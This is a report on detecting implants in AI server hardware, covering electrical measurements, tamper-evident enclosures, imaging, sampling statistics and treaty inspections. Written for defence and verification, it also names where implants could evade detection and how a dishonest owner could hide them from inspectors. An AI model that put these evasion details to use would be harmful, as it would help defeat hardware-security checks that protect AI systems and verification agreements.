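An electrical measurement can sometimes reveal that someone has added a part to a board, which encryption can't do even though it protects the messages between chips. A part connected to a trace adds a little capacitance (the ability to store charge), and usually some resistance and inductance. These change the trace's impedance, which is its opposition to a changing current. They also delay signals slightly and cause faint echoes. A working implant also draws power and gives off electromagnetic waves.

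The size of an implant's electrical effects depends on the implant and its position, but the protection encryption provides does not. A measurement has to be sensitive enough to detect the implant without raising false alarms over heat or ordinary differences between genuine boards.

### Listening for echoes

A fast signal travels smoothly along a trace as long as the impedance stays the same. Where the impedance changes from *Z*₀ to *Z*, part of the signal bounces back. The reflected share of its amplitude is

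Γ = (*Z* − *Z*₀) / (*Z* + *Z*₀)

Suppose an implant lowers the impedance of a 50-ohm trace to 45 ohms at one place. The reflection coefficient Γ is then −5/95, or about −0.053. The reflection is inverted and has about 5 per cent of the signal's amplitude and less than 0.3 per cent of its power.

Time-domain reflectometry sends a pulse down the trace and records the echoes, whose timing shows where the change is. On a typical board, a signal takes about 6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to travel one millimetre, so an echo that returns after 600 picoseconds has travelled to a point about 50 millimetres away and back.

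A short disturbance is harder to detect because its echo is weaker than the formula predicts. If the 45-ohm stretch is only 2 millimetres long, the return to 50 ohms at its far end produces a second echo of opposite sign, 24 picoseconds after the first. If the pulse takes 240 picoseconds to rise, the two echoes largely cancel, leaving about 0.5 per cent of the original pulse's amplitude. Pulses that rise faster avoid this cancellation but need faster equipment.

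Even so, 0.5 per cent of a one-volt pulse is 5 millivolts, and Xu, Mauldin and colleagues (2021) resolved differences of 80 microvolts on an HDMI cable in *A High-Performance, Reconfigurable, Fully Integrated Time-Domain Reflectometry Architecture Using Digital I/Os*. They built the instrument inside a programmable chip, using only its ordinary digital pins. A digital input registers only whether one voltage is higher than another, so the chip compares each point of the echo with a noisy reference many times and calculates the voltage from the share of "higher" results. If that share is near one half, 10,000 comparisons measure it to within about one percentage point, and halving the uncertainty takes four times as many comparisons.

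A chip with this circuit could check its own links repeatedly without a laboratory instrument. But the circuit could separate features on the cable only if they were at least 5 centimetres apart. The calculation of its voltage resolution also assumes a stable board temperature, whereas an AI server heats and cools as its workload changes.

*CAN Radar* (2019) used reflectometry to detect an unauthorised device on a real car's CAN network, the shared bus that joins the car's control units. The proposed method would measure during the gaps between messages, so the test pulses wouldn't disturb the traffic. A server's management buses probably have enough idle time for this, but a busy NVLink connection would have to pause.

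Manufacturing variation is a bigger problem than faint echoes. Board makers commonly allow a tolerance of about 10 per cent on a trace's impedance, so a genuine 50-ohm trace may measure 45 ohms along its whole length. An inspector therefore has to compare the pattern of echoes along the trace with a golden reference, rather than just check that the impedance is within specification.

### Measuring the power network

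Reflectometry covers only the trace it tests. To cover more of the board, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, measured the copper network that supplies power to nearly every active part.

Researchers attached probes to an unpowered board and fed in sine waves at frequencies from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz. This gave a curve of impedance against frequency for each probe point and each pair of points, so five points gave 15 curves. To compare two boards, they calculated the Fréchet distance between their curves. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, this distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The distances between genuine boards show how much variation is normal, and a board fails the test if its distance from them falls outside that range.

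| Boards | Number tested | Difference to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple custom board | 4 | Implants switched on and off | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Due, a hobbyists' board | 5 clean, 5 altered | Three implants on each altered board | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1, with a programmable chip | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All detected, no false alarms |
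| PYNQ-Z2, a similar board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | Errors of both kinds with a single threshold |
| PC motherboard | 4 and 3, from two production lines | One different transistor | Groups fully separated |
| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Different maker | All detected, no false alarms |

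Only the first two rows involve implants. One was a microcontroller of the kind that Monta Elkins used against a router, and it left a clear dip in the curve at about 30 megahertz. The other was a one-ohm resistor in the power line, which lets an attacker track a chip's power use and which raised the impedance at low frequencies from 0.2 to 1.2 ohms.

The perfect scores come from very few boards. A test that wrongly rejected one genuine board in three would still have a 13 per cent chance of accepting all five genuine boards it was given.

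A difference in one transistor among hundreds of parts was enough to separate the two groups of motherboards, but both groups were genuine. The manufacturer had used different transistors on its two production lines, so an inspector with a reference from one line would have rejected every good board from the other. The PYNQ-Z2 boards had a similar problem. Because one genuine board had a chip from another batch, two other genuine boards differed more from it than one of them did from a counterfeit.

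Zhu and colleagues collect references from every batch and compare a suspect board with the nearest ones. With three probe points and four reference boards per group, this method sorted the Arduino Unos correctly. An AI server manufacturer could do the same, but would have to set aside trusted samples each time it changed a supplier.

The method also tolerates ordinary repairs. When the researchers removed the main chips from the PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldered them back, the distance between the old and new curves was at most 11.4, while a suitable alarm threshold was about 100. An attacker could therefore remove a memory chip, reprogram it and solder it back without failing the test. Zhu and colleagues leave the detection of that attack to firmware checks.

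### Where could an implant hide from this test?

Accuracy depends on which points are probed and how many. On the Arduino Due, tests at a single point were between 62 and 91 per cent accurate, while every combination of four points gave 100 per cent. The PC motherboard has more than 30 separate supplies, and the researchers tested one of them. Probing six points on each of 30 supplies would take 630 measurements per board.

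An attacker can also put the implant next to decoupling capacitors, which keep the supply voltage steady. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, single-point measurements taken anywhere else were at best 52.3 per cent accurate in this case, which is close to chance. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant helped, but accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent when the points were at opposite ends of the network. Doubling the number of capacitors made detection even harder.

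Detecting an implant this way is harder on accelerator boards, which need many capacitors to keep the impedance of their power supplies extremely low. If a processor draws 500 amperes and its supply voltage may vary by only 20 millivolts, the impedance has to stay below 0.02/500 ohms, or 40 millionths of an ohm, which is 5,000 times lower than on the custom test board. A small implant connected to that supply would hardly change the reading. However, an implant on a management bus would more likely take its power from one of the small supplies nearby, which probably resemble those on the tested boards more closely.

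An implant that doesn't use the board's power supply may escape detection. Zhu and colleagues considered implants powered by batteries, energy collected from the surroundings, or data signals, and wrote that nobody had reported an attack using any of these sources. But Hudson's two-contact implant, presented four years earlier, took its power from a data signal.

The paper claims that the test can detect an added capacitance of 1.8 femtofarads, nearly 70 times less than the capacitance of one of the smallest chip packages. This figure comes from a simulation of the simplest board, and it doesn't match the paper's own inputs. The limit is supposed to be 0.005% of the microcontroller's capacitance of 0.9 nanofarads, which is 45 femtofarads.

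Zhu and colleagues report no tests at different temperatures. They expect ageing to help expose recycled boards because it changes a board's materials. Ageing would presumably also make a genuine server that has run hot for three years look different from a new reference.

### Can a simulation replace the trusted sample?

A buyer may have a board's design files but no sample from a factory it trusts. In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried to calculate the reference measurement from the files. They simulated how a board's 1.8-volt supply should reflect signals, then measured the real board with different numbers of capacitors fitted to imitate tampering.

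An added part shifts the frequency at which the supply network resonates:

*f* = 1 / (2π√(*LC*))

Here *L* is the inductance and *C* the capacitance. With two capacitors on the board, the resonance was at 234 megahertz. An extra 1 per cent of capacitance would lower it by about half a per cent, or 1.2 megahertz. But even for a board with no parts on it, the simulation differed from the measurement by 17.2 megahertz. Safa and colleagues therefore compared the curves with a method that tolerates small shifts and gives a lower score for a closer match.

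| Design in the simulation | Score of the correct board | Lowest score of a wrong board |
|---|---|---|
| 2 capacitors | 23.8 | 41.8 |
| 3 capacitors | 30 | 33 |
| 5 capacitors | 21.3 | 60.2 |
| 7 capacitors | 170 | 715 |
| 9 capacitors | 212 | 1,210 |

The correct board had the lowest score every time, but no single threshold works for all five designs. A threshold loose enough to accept the correct board with nine capacitors would also accept the wrong boards in the first three rows. The scores of 30 and 33 are almost the same because the missing capacitor was on a neighbouring supply. Safa and colleagues count this as a detectable difference, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates, and ordinary variation between boards could easily be larger than that difference.

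The simulation also requires the small unwanted resistance and inductance of every capacitor. The researchers changed these values in the simulation to imitate counterfeit parts, and the scores rose to between 856 and 1,205. They took this as evidence that the test would catch poor copies. But a genuine board would also fail if the buyer had the wrong values for its parts, and Safa and colleagues note that even the vendors may not know these values precisely.

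### Delay, power use and emissions

An added part also delays the signal. A small capacitance *C* in the middle of a trace with impedance *Z*₀ adds a delay of roughly *Z*₀*C*/2. One of the smallest chip packages adds about 0.12 picofarads, which delays the signal on a 50-ohm trace by about 3 picoseconds. The path from a processor board to the front of a Vera Rubin tray is about 500 millimetres long, and a signal takes about 3,000 picoseconds to cross it. If warming slowed the signal by 0.1 per cent, it would add as much delay as the implant.

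Some researchers have timed signals through JTAG, a test connection that links the larger chips on many boards in a chain. Zhu and colleagues object that this protects only chips with a JTAG connection and doesn't detect an implant that doesn't alter the chain.

Power monitoring is meant to detect the power an implant draws. Bhunia (2022), in *PCB-Level Trojan Insertion System*, built a board with implants and measured a rise in its current when the implants became active. An implant that waits for a trigger would draw much less until triggered. Detection is also harder on a large machine, because a 10-milliwatt implant adds only one part in 100,000 to the power draw of a 1,000-watt board, and the AI workload itself causes far larger swings. A sensor on one small supply, such as the BMC's, would be more likely to detect the implant.

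Harrison and colleagues list studies that record a running circuit's electromagnetic emissions, including one that uses them to track which steps a processor is executing. An inspector comparing two recordings from an AI server would probably have to run exactly the same job each time, because the accelerators' emissions depend on the job.

Measurements on running equipment can be much less sensitive than bench tests. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier method that measures the capacitance of a working device's power supply. The smallest added capacitor it detected was 0.1 microfarads, about a hundred times the capacitance of the microcontroller in their own experiment. Another method uses small oscillators inside a chip. Their speed varies with the supply voltage, which can reveal some changes to the surrounding board, but only the chip's manufacturer can add them.

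### When to measure, and what to compare with

A one-off test, such as Zhu and colleagues' impedance measurement, can detect only implants that are on the board during the test. It misses any that are fitted later or that a dishonest owner has temporarily removed. Continuous monitoring solves this problem, but the sensors must be designed into the server and keep working as the machine heats up, vibrates and changes workload.

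A remote customer also needs a reason to trust the readings, because an owner who operates the sensor can falsify them. If the reflectometer were built into the GPU, the GPU could presumably include the readings in its signed attestation report, and the owner would have to attack the GPU to change them.

Nearly every test needs a golden reference, which is a trusted baseline to compare the board against. Papers often call a method "golden-free" because it needs no trusted physical sample, but most such methods still use a design file or an earlier measurement of the same board. The choice of reference determines which attacks the test can find.

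| Reference | Implant fitted at the factory | Implant fitted after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sample of the same board | Detectable | Detectable |
| Design files | Detectable, unless someone altered the files | Detectable |
| The board's own measurement on arrival | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Other boards of the same type | Detectable only if enough of them are clean | Detectable if it affects only a few |

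A baseline measured when a board arrives can help reveal later tampering, but not an implant added at the factory. Suppose a clean board has a capacitance of 100 picofarads at some test point, and someone at the factory adds an implant of 1 picofarad. The buyer measures 101 on arrival and records it as normal. A year later the board still measures 101, so it passes. If someone then added another 1-picofarad implant in the data centre, the reading would rise to 102 and cause an alarm.

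Getting a trusted sample is also difficult. Zhu and colleagues suggest buying directly from the original manufacturer, or reverse engineering one board to confirm that it is clean. This usually destroys the board, so the buyer would measure it first and keep the curves.

Software that examines a board's design files can help detect alterations to them. Bhunia trained a machine-learning program on board designs into which another program had inserted many artificial implants, and reports very high accuracy in recognising altered designs. Safa and colleagues point out that such methods examine the circuit's description, so they can't detect a physical change that isn't in it.

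### Enclosures that notice an intruder

A manufacturer can enclose the board and measure the enclosure instead of the board itself. In one design, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the electronics. Drilling through it breaks or shifts a conductor, and a circuit inside then deletes the secret keys. Some commercial security modules already erase keys when they detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues also mention more drastic responses, such as igniting a thin reactive layer on the chip.

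The mesh needs power to detect an attack, so an attacker might wait until the machine is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using batteries, or even supplying constant power during shipping. They also describe an enclosure that avoids the problem by serving as the key itself.

Suppose the enclosure is a film with 256 fine tracks, and a circuit inside compares their capacitances in pairs. It records a one if the first track of a pair has the higher value and a zero otherwise. Manufacturing differences make each film slightly different, so the 128 results form a key unique to that film. The circuit calculates the key at start-up and uses it to decrypt the stored secrets. If someone cut a hole in the film while the power was off, some of the results change, the key is wrong, and the secrets stay encrypted. While the machine is running, the same circuit monitors the film continuously and erases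 the key if anything changes.

Comparing tracks in pairs cancels much of the effect of temperature, because both tracks warm together. But when two tracks have nearly equal readings, the higher one may still become the lower one, so a practical design has to correct a few wrong bits. The more errors it corrects, the larger the hole an attacker can make without losing the key.

A third kind of enclosure fills the space inside a metal case with radio waves and monitors how they reflect. A wire or probe pushed through an opening changes the pattern. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a surface with adjustable reflections to this design. Zhu and colleagues consider radio sensing unsuitable against supply-chain attacks. An implant that was already on the board when the case closed would be part of the normal pattern.

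AI accelerators are difficult to enclose. Each draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Data connections and any liquid-cooling pipes must pass through the protected boundary. An NVL72's backplane has 5,000 cables, about 280 for each of its 18 compute trays, and a badly placed conductor could disrupt the signals on any of them. An enclosure around the entire rack would keep those cables inside, but it would be far larger than a typical security module and would still need openings for coolant, power and network connections.

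Technicians would have to open the enclosure to replace a failed part, and opening it looks much like an attack. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts could interrupt training, since even a low rate per chip becomes a nuisance in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each alert erases the keys, someone trusted has to install new ones.

These drawbacks may be acceptable when the owner is the adversary, because almost no other measure limits what an owner can do with a server in private. They are harder to justify for a company that owns its servers and mainly worries about an implant fitted before delivery.

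### How far can anyone trust the detection rates?

In most studies, researchers test a method against implants they made themselves. Bhunia argued in 2022 that this undermines the evaluation and makes it impossible to compare methods. Harrison and colleagues made the same complaint in 2025. They found few papers that measure how much a realistic implant disturbs a circuit, and knew of no comprehensive study of the uncertainty caused by manufacturing differences and the environment.

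Variation in the readings from genuine boards can affect detection more than the implant does. Suppose these readings follow a bell curve, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above their average, the rule that Zhu and colleagues suggest. An implant that raises the reading by five standard deviations will trigger the alarm about 98 per cent of the time. If changing temperatures double the spread of genuine readings, and the owner raises the threshold to keep the same rate of false alarms, the same implant triggers the alarm only 31 per cent of the time. A study that tests every board at room temperature would report the 98 per cent figure.

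Bhunia's remedy was a shared set of test cases, which makes comparisons fairer. His software inserts many kinds of implants into board designs, and he tried it on ten open-source designs. He also connected working test circuits to PC motherboards. Plugging in a USB device could make them leak sound or network data and, combined with audio playback, could freeze the computer or change its fan speed. Harrison and colleagues doubt that benchmarks are enough while nobody knows how hard they are compared with real attacks. They would like researchers to state the probability that a method detects a particular attack. Zhu and colleagues had made some progress toward this by measuring several genuine boards of each design and simulating larger manufacturing tolerances.

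The evidence is thinnest for AI hardware. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists tamper-resistant hardware as an unsolved problem. A year later, O'Gara and colleagues wrote that existing protections had not been extensively tested with the high-performance chips used for AI training. They expected such tests to be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation and suggested starting with programmable chips. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Safa and colleagues used boards far simpler than an accelerator board. The reflectometry experiments used an HDMI cable and a car's network, not a server backplane.

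A backplane might be a good place for reflectometry. Its thousands of cables have no capacitors or chips along them to complicate the reading, and cables of the same length and type should produce similar echoes, so a tester could look for any cable whose echoes differ. A manufacturer could presumably also record the settings each link ends up with after training at the factory and compare them with later ones. Removing and reinserting a tray probably changes the connectors' contacts slightly each time, so a tester would first need to measure how much an untouched cable's echoes vary after a normal repair.

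## Can inspection find an implant, and how many boards must be checked?

An inspector can also look for the added part rather than its electrical effects. A chip that barely changes a trace's impedance still takes up space, so a sharp enough image of the right spot will show it. But no single imaging method covers every spot on a board, and an implant may look like an ordinary component even in a clear image.

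### What do cameras and X-rays show?

A camera records colours, shapes, part markings and printed text within seconds. A microscope shows individual pins and traces but covers much less of the board at a time. Either would probably have shown the extra circuit on the underside of the counterfeit Cisco switch. Neither can show what is under a chip or a cooling plate, or in the board's inner layers.

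An ordinary, two-dimensional X-ray image is a shadow of everything in the beam's path. It can reveal a part under a chip, but it shows all the board's layers on top of each other. The share of the beam that gets through a material is

e^(−*μt*)

Here *t* is the thickness, and *μ* depends on the material and the X-ray energy. At 100 kiloelectronvolts, *μ* is about 0.43 per centimetre for silicon and 4.1 for copper. A chip 0.3 millimetres thick therefore dims the beam by about 1.3 per cent, roughly as much as a copper layer 0.03 millimetres thick. On a board with many copper layers, an inspector could easily overlook the silicon. The chip's solder joints and metal contacts block more of the beam, so they are easier to see.

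X-ray tomography combines pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image, which an inspector can examine layer by layer to find a chip buried inside the board. Flat boards are awkward to scan this way because a beam from the side has to cross the board's full width, and very little gets through. Laminography, a variant for flat objects, avoids those angles.

Look-alike components are harder to detect. A chip built into a capacitor's housing would look like a capacitor on camera. An X-ray image could reveal silicon and fine wires where the capacitor's metal plates should be. But X-rays don't show printed markings, and Mehta and colleagues say that X-rays alone can't identify components and recommend combining several methods. Even a combination would miss a genuine memory chip with altered contents.

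| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Surface parts, colours, markings | Anything covered, very fine detail | Seconds |
| Optical microscope | Pins, traces, tiny surface parts | Anything covered | Minutes |
| Two-dimensional X-ray | Solder joints, parts under chips | Depth, thin silicon behind copper | Less than for tomography |
| X-ray tomography | Inner layers, buried parts, insides of components | Markings, contents of memory | Hours |
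| Thermal camera | Heat from working parts | Parts that are idle or use little power | Minutes |
| Terahertz imaging | Materials inside plastic packages | Anything behind metal | Minutes |

The times come from Mehta and colleagues' 2020 review and are only rough categories.

### How accurate is automated inspection?

People are slow and unreliable at comparing thousands of tiny parts, so researchers are trying to automate the work. *FPIC* (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, 2022) reports a rapid move towards machine learning, but also a shortage of the labelled public images needed to train it.

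*FICS-PCB*, by Lu, Mehta and colleagues, is one of the larger public collections of circuit-board images, with 9,912 images of 31 boards and 77,347 labelled components. The researchers trained several programs to tell capacitors from resistors, and two neural networks were right more than 97 per cent of the time. When the programs were trained on dimly lit images and tested on brightly lit ones, accuracy fell by nearly 60 per cent for a program that relied on colour and by about 5 per cent for the better of the two networks. Changes of scale and camera also reduced accuracy.

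Telling a capacitor from a resistor is much easier than finding an implant. Lu and colleagues review earlier studies of a more similar task, detecting missing, shifted or substituted parts. One study detected missing capacitors and resistors with 90 per cent accuracy, and the best result for all such faults together was 86 per cent. The largest test set reported in these studies had only 100 images. The faults were also accidental, whereas an attacker would try to make an implant look right.

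Mehta, True and colleagues (2022) later published what they describe as the first comprehensive public collection of X-ray images of boards, including tomography scans.

### How would this work on an accelerator board?

The most crowded camera image in the collection by Lu and colleagues shows 478 components, while a Vera Rubin processor board has 17,000. A program that misjudged 3 per cent of components would make about 510 mistakes on one such board. To raise a false alarm on only one genuine board in a hundred, it could wrongly flag no more than about one component in 1.7 million. A program with a trusted image of the board should make fewer mistakes, because comparing two pictures of the same spot is easier than naming the part in it, but its error rate would have to be about 50,000 times lower than 3 per cent.

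Inspection takes longer when the inspector wants more detail. The camera that Lu and colleagues used could photograph each side of a 50 by 40 centimetre board in one or a few pictures, at 118 pixels per centimetre. A part of 1 by 2 millimetres, the size of the chip in Bloomberg's pictures, would cover about 12 by 24 pixels. At its highest magnification, their microscope would show the same part at about 92 by 184 pixels, but covering both sides of the board would take some 2,200 overlapping pictures, or about six hours at ten seconds each.

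Tomography takes far longer. If the detector is 2,000 pixels wide and each pixel has to represent 0.02 millimetres, one scan covers a strip only 40 millimetres wide. The whole board would need about 130 scans, which would take more than five days at an hour per scan. Published scans are often of small samples. The *Cone-Beam Computed Laminography Dataset of a Keyboard Circuit Board* (2025), for example, covers a piece no larger than 39 by 25 millimetres. According to *An Overview of 3D X-Ray Reconstruction Algorithms for PCB Inspection*, the X-ray machines that factories use on the production line can't examine fully assembled, multi-layer boards at high resolution.

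Better detectors may shorten scans. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a three-dimensional scan of a chip's circuit in just over 10 hours, compared with 210 hours for an earlier scan of the same circuit. Data from less than two hours of scanning would have given almost the same detail. The scan covered wiring inside a chip, so these times don't apply to boards.

An inspector could save most of the inspection time by scanning only the areas where an implant would be most useful, such as around the BMC, its flash memory and the security chip. If five scans covered these areas, inspecting a board would take five hours. But an attacker who knew which areas the inspector scans could attach the implant to the same trace a few centimetres away.

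The collection by Lu and colleagues contains only circuit boards, so it doesn't show how well automated inspection would work on a cable backplane. The Vera Rubin spine has 5,000 cables and therefore about 10,000 cable ends. A camera can capture only the outer ones, and the bundled copper wires overlap in an X-ray image. But the cables are much alike, so an inspector could compare each connector with its neighbours, and any extra electronics would look out of place among plain wires.

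### Checking parts lists, weight and firmware

Most inspections compare the board with a golden reference. Harrison and colleagues explain that inspectors usually need trusted images, because data sheets rarely describe a chip's texture or markings precisely, and they allow its size to vary considerably.

A manufacturer can also check a board against its own parts list, which gives the name and position of every component, and its layout files, which show the traces on every layer. Mehta and colleagues propose software that photographs a board, identifies its components, and produces a parts list to compare with the official one. It worked fairly well under controlled conditions but much worse under realistic ones. A buyer without the official list could send the generated list to the manufacturer for checking.

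The parts list and the layout catch different changes. Many boards have empty positions for optional components. If an attacker puts an implant in one, the layout will show a part there, and only the parts list will show that the position should be empty. If an attacker cuts a trace and reroutes it inside the board, the parts list will still match, but the board will differ from the layout.

To check the traces, an inspector has to recover the connections from an X-ray CT scan. *Automated 3D semantic segmentation of PCB X-ray CT images and netlist extraction* (2025) describes a neural network that labels the structures in such a scan so that software can extract a list of connections. *A Framework for PCB Design File Reconstruction from X-ray CT Annotations* describes how to turn similar labels into design files. These tools could expose an added connection like the one in the counterfeit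 switch. They would probably miss Hudson's implant, because it replaced a resistor and used the same two contacts, so the connections and the number of parts would still match the design.

Factories often use an in-circuit test, which presses small pins against up to thousands of points on the board and measures the components between them. This might reveal that Hudson's "resistor" didn't behave like one. But the test checks only the points the pins touch, and the pins can't reach many points on a dense, multi-layer board.

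Weighing is quick but far too imprecise to detect small implants. A chip of 1 by 2 by 0.5 millimetres weighs roughly 2.5 milligrams. If the weight of genuine 2-kilogram boards varies by 0.1 per cent because of differences in solder and copper, that is 2 grams, or 800 times the weight of the chip. Scales could expose an empty dummy server or perhaps a tracker with a large battery.

Reading back the firmware means copying the contents of a memory chip and comparing them with the manufacturer's version. This exposes a reprogrammed chip but not an implant like Hudson's. Inspectors should read the chip directly with the machine switched off, because a compromised BMC could return a clean copy of its own firmware. They could also record the bus during start-up and compare the recording with the chip's contents, as F-Secure did with the counterfeit switch. Settings are harder to check because they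 legitimately differ between machines.

### How many boards must an inspector check?

Nobody could examine every board for five days, so an inspector would have to choose a sample. Suppose an owner has *N* boards, of which *m* have implants, and the inspector picks *n* at random. If the inspection never misses an implant, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ

If 10 boards among 10,000 have been altered, a random sample of 300 has a chance of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent, of including at least one of them. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the inspector has to check about 2,600 boards.

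| Boards checked out of 10,000 | 1 altered board | 10 altered boards | 100 altered boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 2,600 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A sample of 300 is therefore enough to expose a factory that alters one board in a hundred. It is almost useless against a spy who has altered a single board, because a 95 per cent chance of finding that board requires checking 9,500 out of 10,000. A company worried about targeted tampering would do better to inspect all the machines that run its most valuable model than to spread the same effort across its whole fleet.

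If each check catches only 90 per cent of implants, the inspector must check about 2,900 boards instead of 2,600. This assumes the misses are independent, which is unlikely if the implants are identical.

The boards also have to be chosen individually, although examining whole racks would be more convenient because opening a rack interrupts its work anyway. At 36 processor boards per rack, 10,000 boards fill about 278 racks, and 2,600 boards fill about 72. If the ten implants are in ten different racks, checking 72 whole racks still has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all ten are in one rack, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

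Scanning time also limits how many boards can be checked. At 130 hours per board, full tomography scans of 2,600 boards would take 50 scanners about nine months. With only five scans per board, the same scanners would finish in about 11 days.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a faster method can check all 10,000 boards, detecting 90 per cent of implants and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine boards.

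| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 altered boards | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 genuine boards | about 100 | about 9,890 |

The inspector now has about 109 suspect boards, of which only 9 have implants. About eleven in twelve flagged boards are therefore genuine, even though the method is right about 99 per cent of the time. False alarms outnumber correct detections because there are so many more genuine boards than boards with implants.

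A second test can separate the altered boards from the genuine ones. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it will flag about eight of the nine altered boards and one of the hundred genuine ones. Repeating the first test wouldn't achieve this, because a genuine board that failed because the factory used a different supplier's transistor will fail again. The second test should check something different, for example by using an X-ray scan after a camera check, and an engineer should examine the boards that fail both tests.

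Tomography of 109 boards at 130 hours each is still a lot of work, but 50 scanners could do it in about 12 days. The most practical approach is probably to check every board quickly and then examine the suspect ones more thoroughly. This works only if the quick check can detect the kind of implant in question, and a camera, for example, would miss a chip buried inside the board.

### Inspections under an international agreement

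Governments may one day agree to limit some kinds of AI development and want to check each other's compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could do this with methods from nuclear arms control. Baker offers this design as evidence that such checks are possible, not as a recommendation.

States would declare where their advanced AI chips are and give each chip's unique identifier. Inspectors would arrive at random times with little notice and choose a random sample of identifiers. The operator would have to produce those chips, and the inspectors would check that each one was there and that nobody had tampered with it. Cameras would watch data centres, storage sites and vehicles in transit. Inspectors could also interview staff and collect tips.

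Baker estimates the sample size with a formula that allows the inspector to pick the same item twice:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *m*/*N*)

Here *p* is the desired chance of detection. For 10 altered boards among 10,000 and a 95 per cent chance, the formula gives about 3,000 checks, slightly more than the 2,600 needed if no board is checked twice. The formula suits repeated visits, because an inspector may select the same board on more than one visit. Ten visits of 300 boards each give about a 95 per cent chance of detection, if the implants stay in place.

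Baker considered much larger violations. If cheating requires at least 10,000 to 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020 and carried out 2,900 inspections at nuclear sites. Ten altered boards would be very hard to find in a national stock of chips, but they might be enough to falsify an important report or steal a model.

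Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although weaker earlier ones repeatedly missed secret facilities. This record is only partly encouraging, because enriching uranium in centrifuges releases particles that inspectors can detect at some distance. Baker knows of no equivalent for AI, and an implant leaves no such trace outside the server.

### What if the owner is hiding something?

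An owner who wants to cheat knows where the implants are and can try to keep inspectors away from them. The inspectors would need at least four things:

- *A complete list of machines, fixed before the visit.* The inspectors must choose from it themselves. Baker suggests that sites keep each chip for a minimum time after it arrives, so that an operator can't claim to have just shipped out the ones selected.
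- *Control of the doors.* Otherwise staff could move altered boards into a room that the inspectors have already searched. The inspectors must also look for undeclared rooms and chips.
- *Their own instruments and references.* The owner could supply a "golden" board with the same implant as all the others, or a scanner that hides it.
- *Physical access to the boards.* Identifiers aren't enough, because labels can be moved and a genuine chip may sit on a tampered board.

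Short notice makes cheating harder but may not prevent it. Under one type of nuclear agreement, inspectors already at a site can demand access with two hours' notice, down from 24 hours under the older rule. If opening a tray and removing an implant took 15 minutes, one technician could remove eight in two hours. Cameras that run between visits are therefore as important as the visits, and inspectors have to make sure the owner can't falsify the recordings.

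Tamper-evident construction would reduce the work of inspection. O'Gara and colleagues use this term for measures that let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, such as mounting components in a way that shows whether someone has taken them apart and put them back.

How well inspections deter an owner depends on what happens after discovery. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between owners who will spend heavily on tampering but want to avoid being caught and owners who don't mind being caught. A 26 per cent chance of discovery at every visit may be enough to deter the more cautious owners. An owner who doesn't mind being caught can refuse to let the inspectors in, but then the other side at least knows that the agreement has failed.

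### Objections about secrecy, cost and damage

A detailed X-ray scan contains most of what a competitor needs to copy a board, so some manufacturers may deliberately make such scans difficult. To keep attackers from studying a board's circuits, Mehta and colleagues suggest resins inside the board that hide them from X-rays, and Harrison and colleagues recommend an X-ray-blocking coating. Either would also stop an inspector from finding an implant underneath.

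Owners might also fear that an inspector will steal a model or install an implant. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks, or just the fear of them, could make AI developers race harder, and that military users have even more to protect. Baker points out, however, that almost all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed those of their nuclear weapon bases. But Baker also says that someone has to develop secure, private and affordable ways of checking the hardware. One possibility is a scanner that compares a board with a reference and displays only "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have to trust the scanner, and with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate they would still argue over the failures.

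Baker's rough estimate of the cost of inspections is fairly low. It assumes that examining one chip puts a hundred out of use for a day. Even if AI chips produced all the world's economic output, the interruptions would cost about 0.006 per cent of it, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections. The estimate does not allow for a scan that takes five days. If inspectors took a tray away for a week, the owner would need a spare that the inspectors had already checked.

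Inspection can also damage what it examines. Photographing the surface under a cooling plate requires removing the plate and refitting it properly. Checking the inside of a chip may destroy it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining destructive tests with "cut and choose", in which the inspector picks some chips at random to destroy and the owner uses the rest. Non-destructive X-ray methods for chips were still at an early stage when the paper appeared. Cut and choose works best when the owner has many cheap copies and a cheater would have to alter a large share of them. If ten boards among 10,000 were altered, the inspector would have to destroy about 2,600 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Destructive tests are more realistic for the few boards that other checks have flagged.
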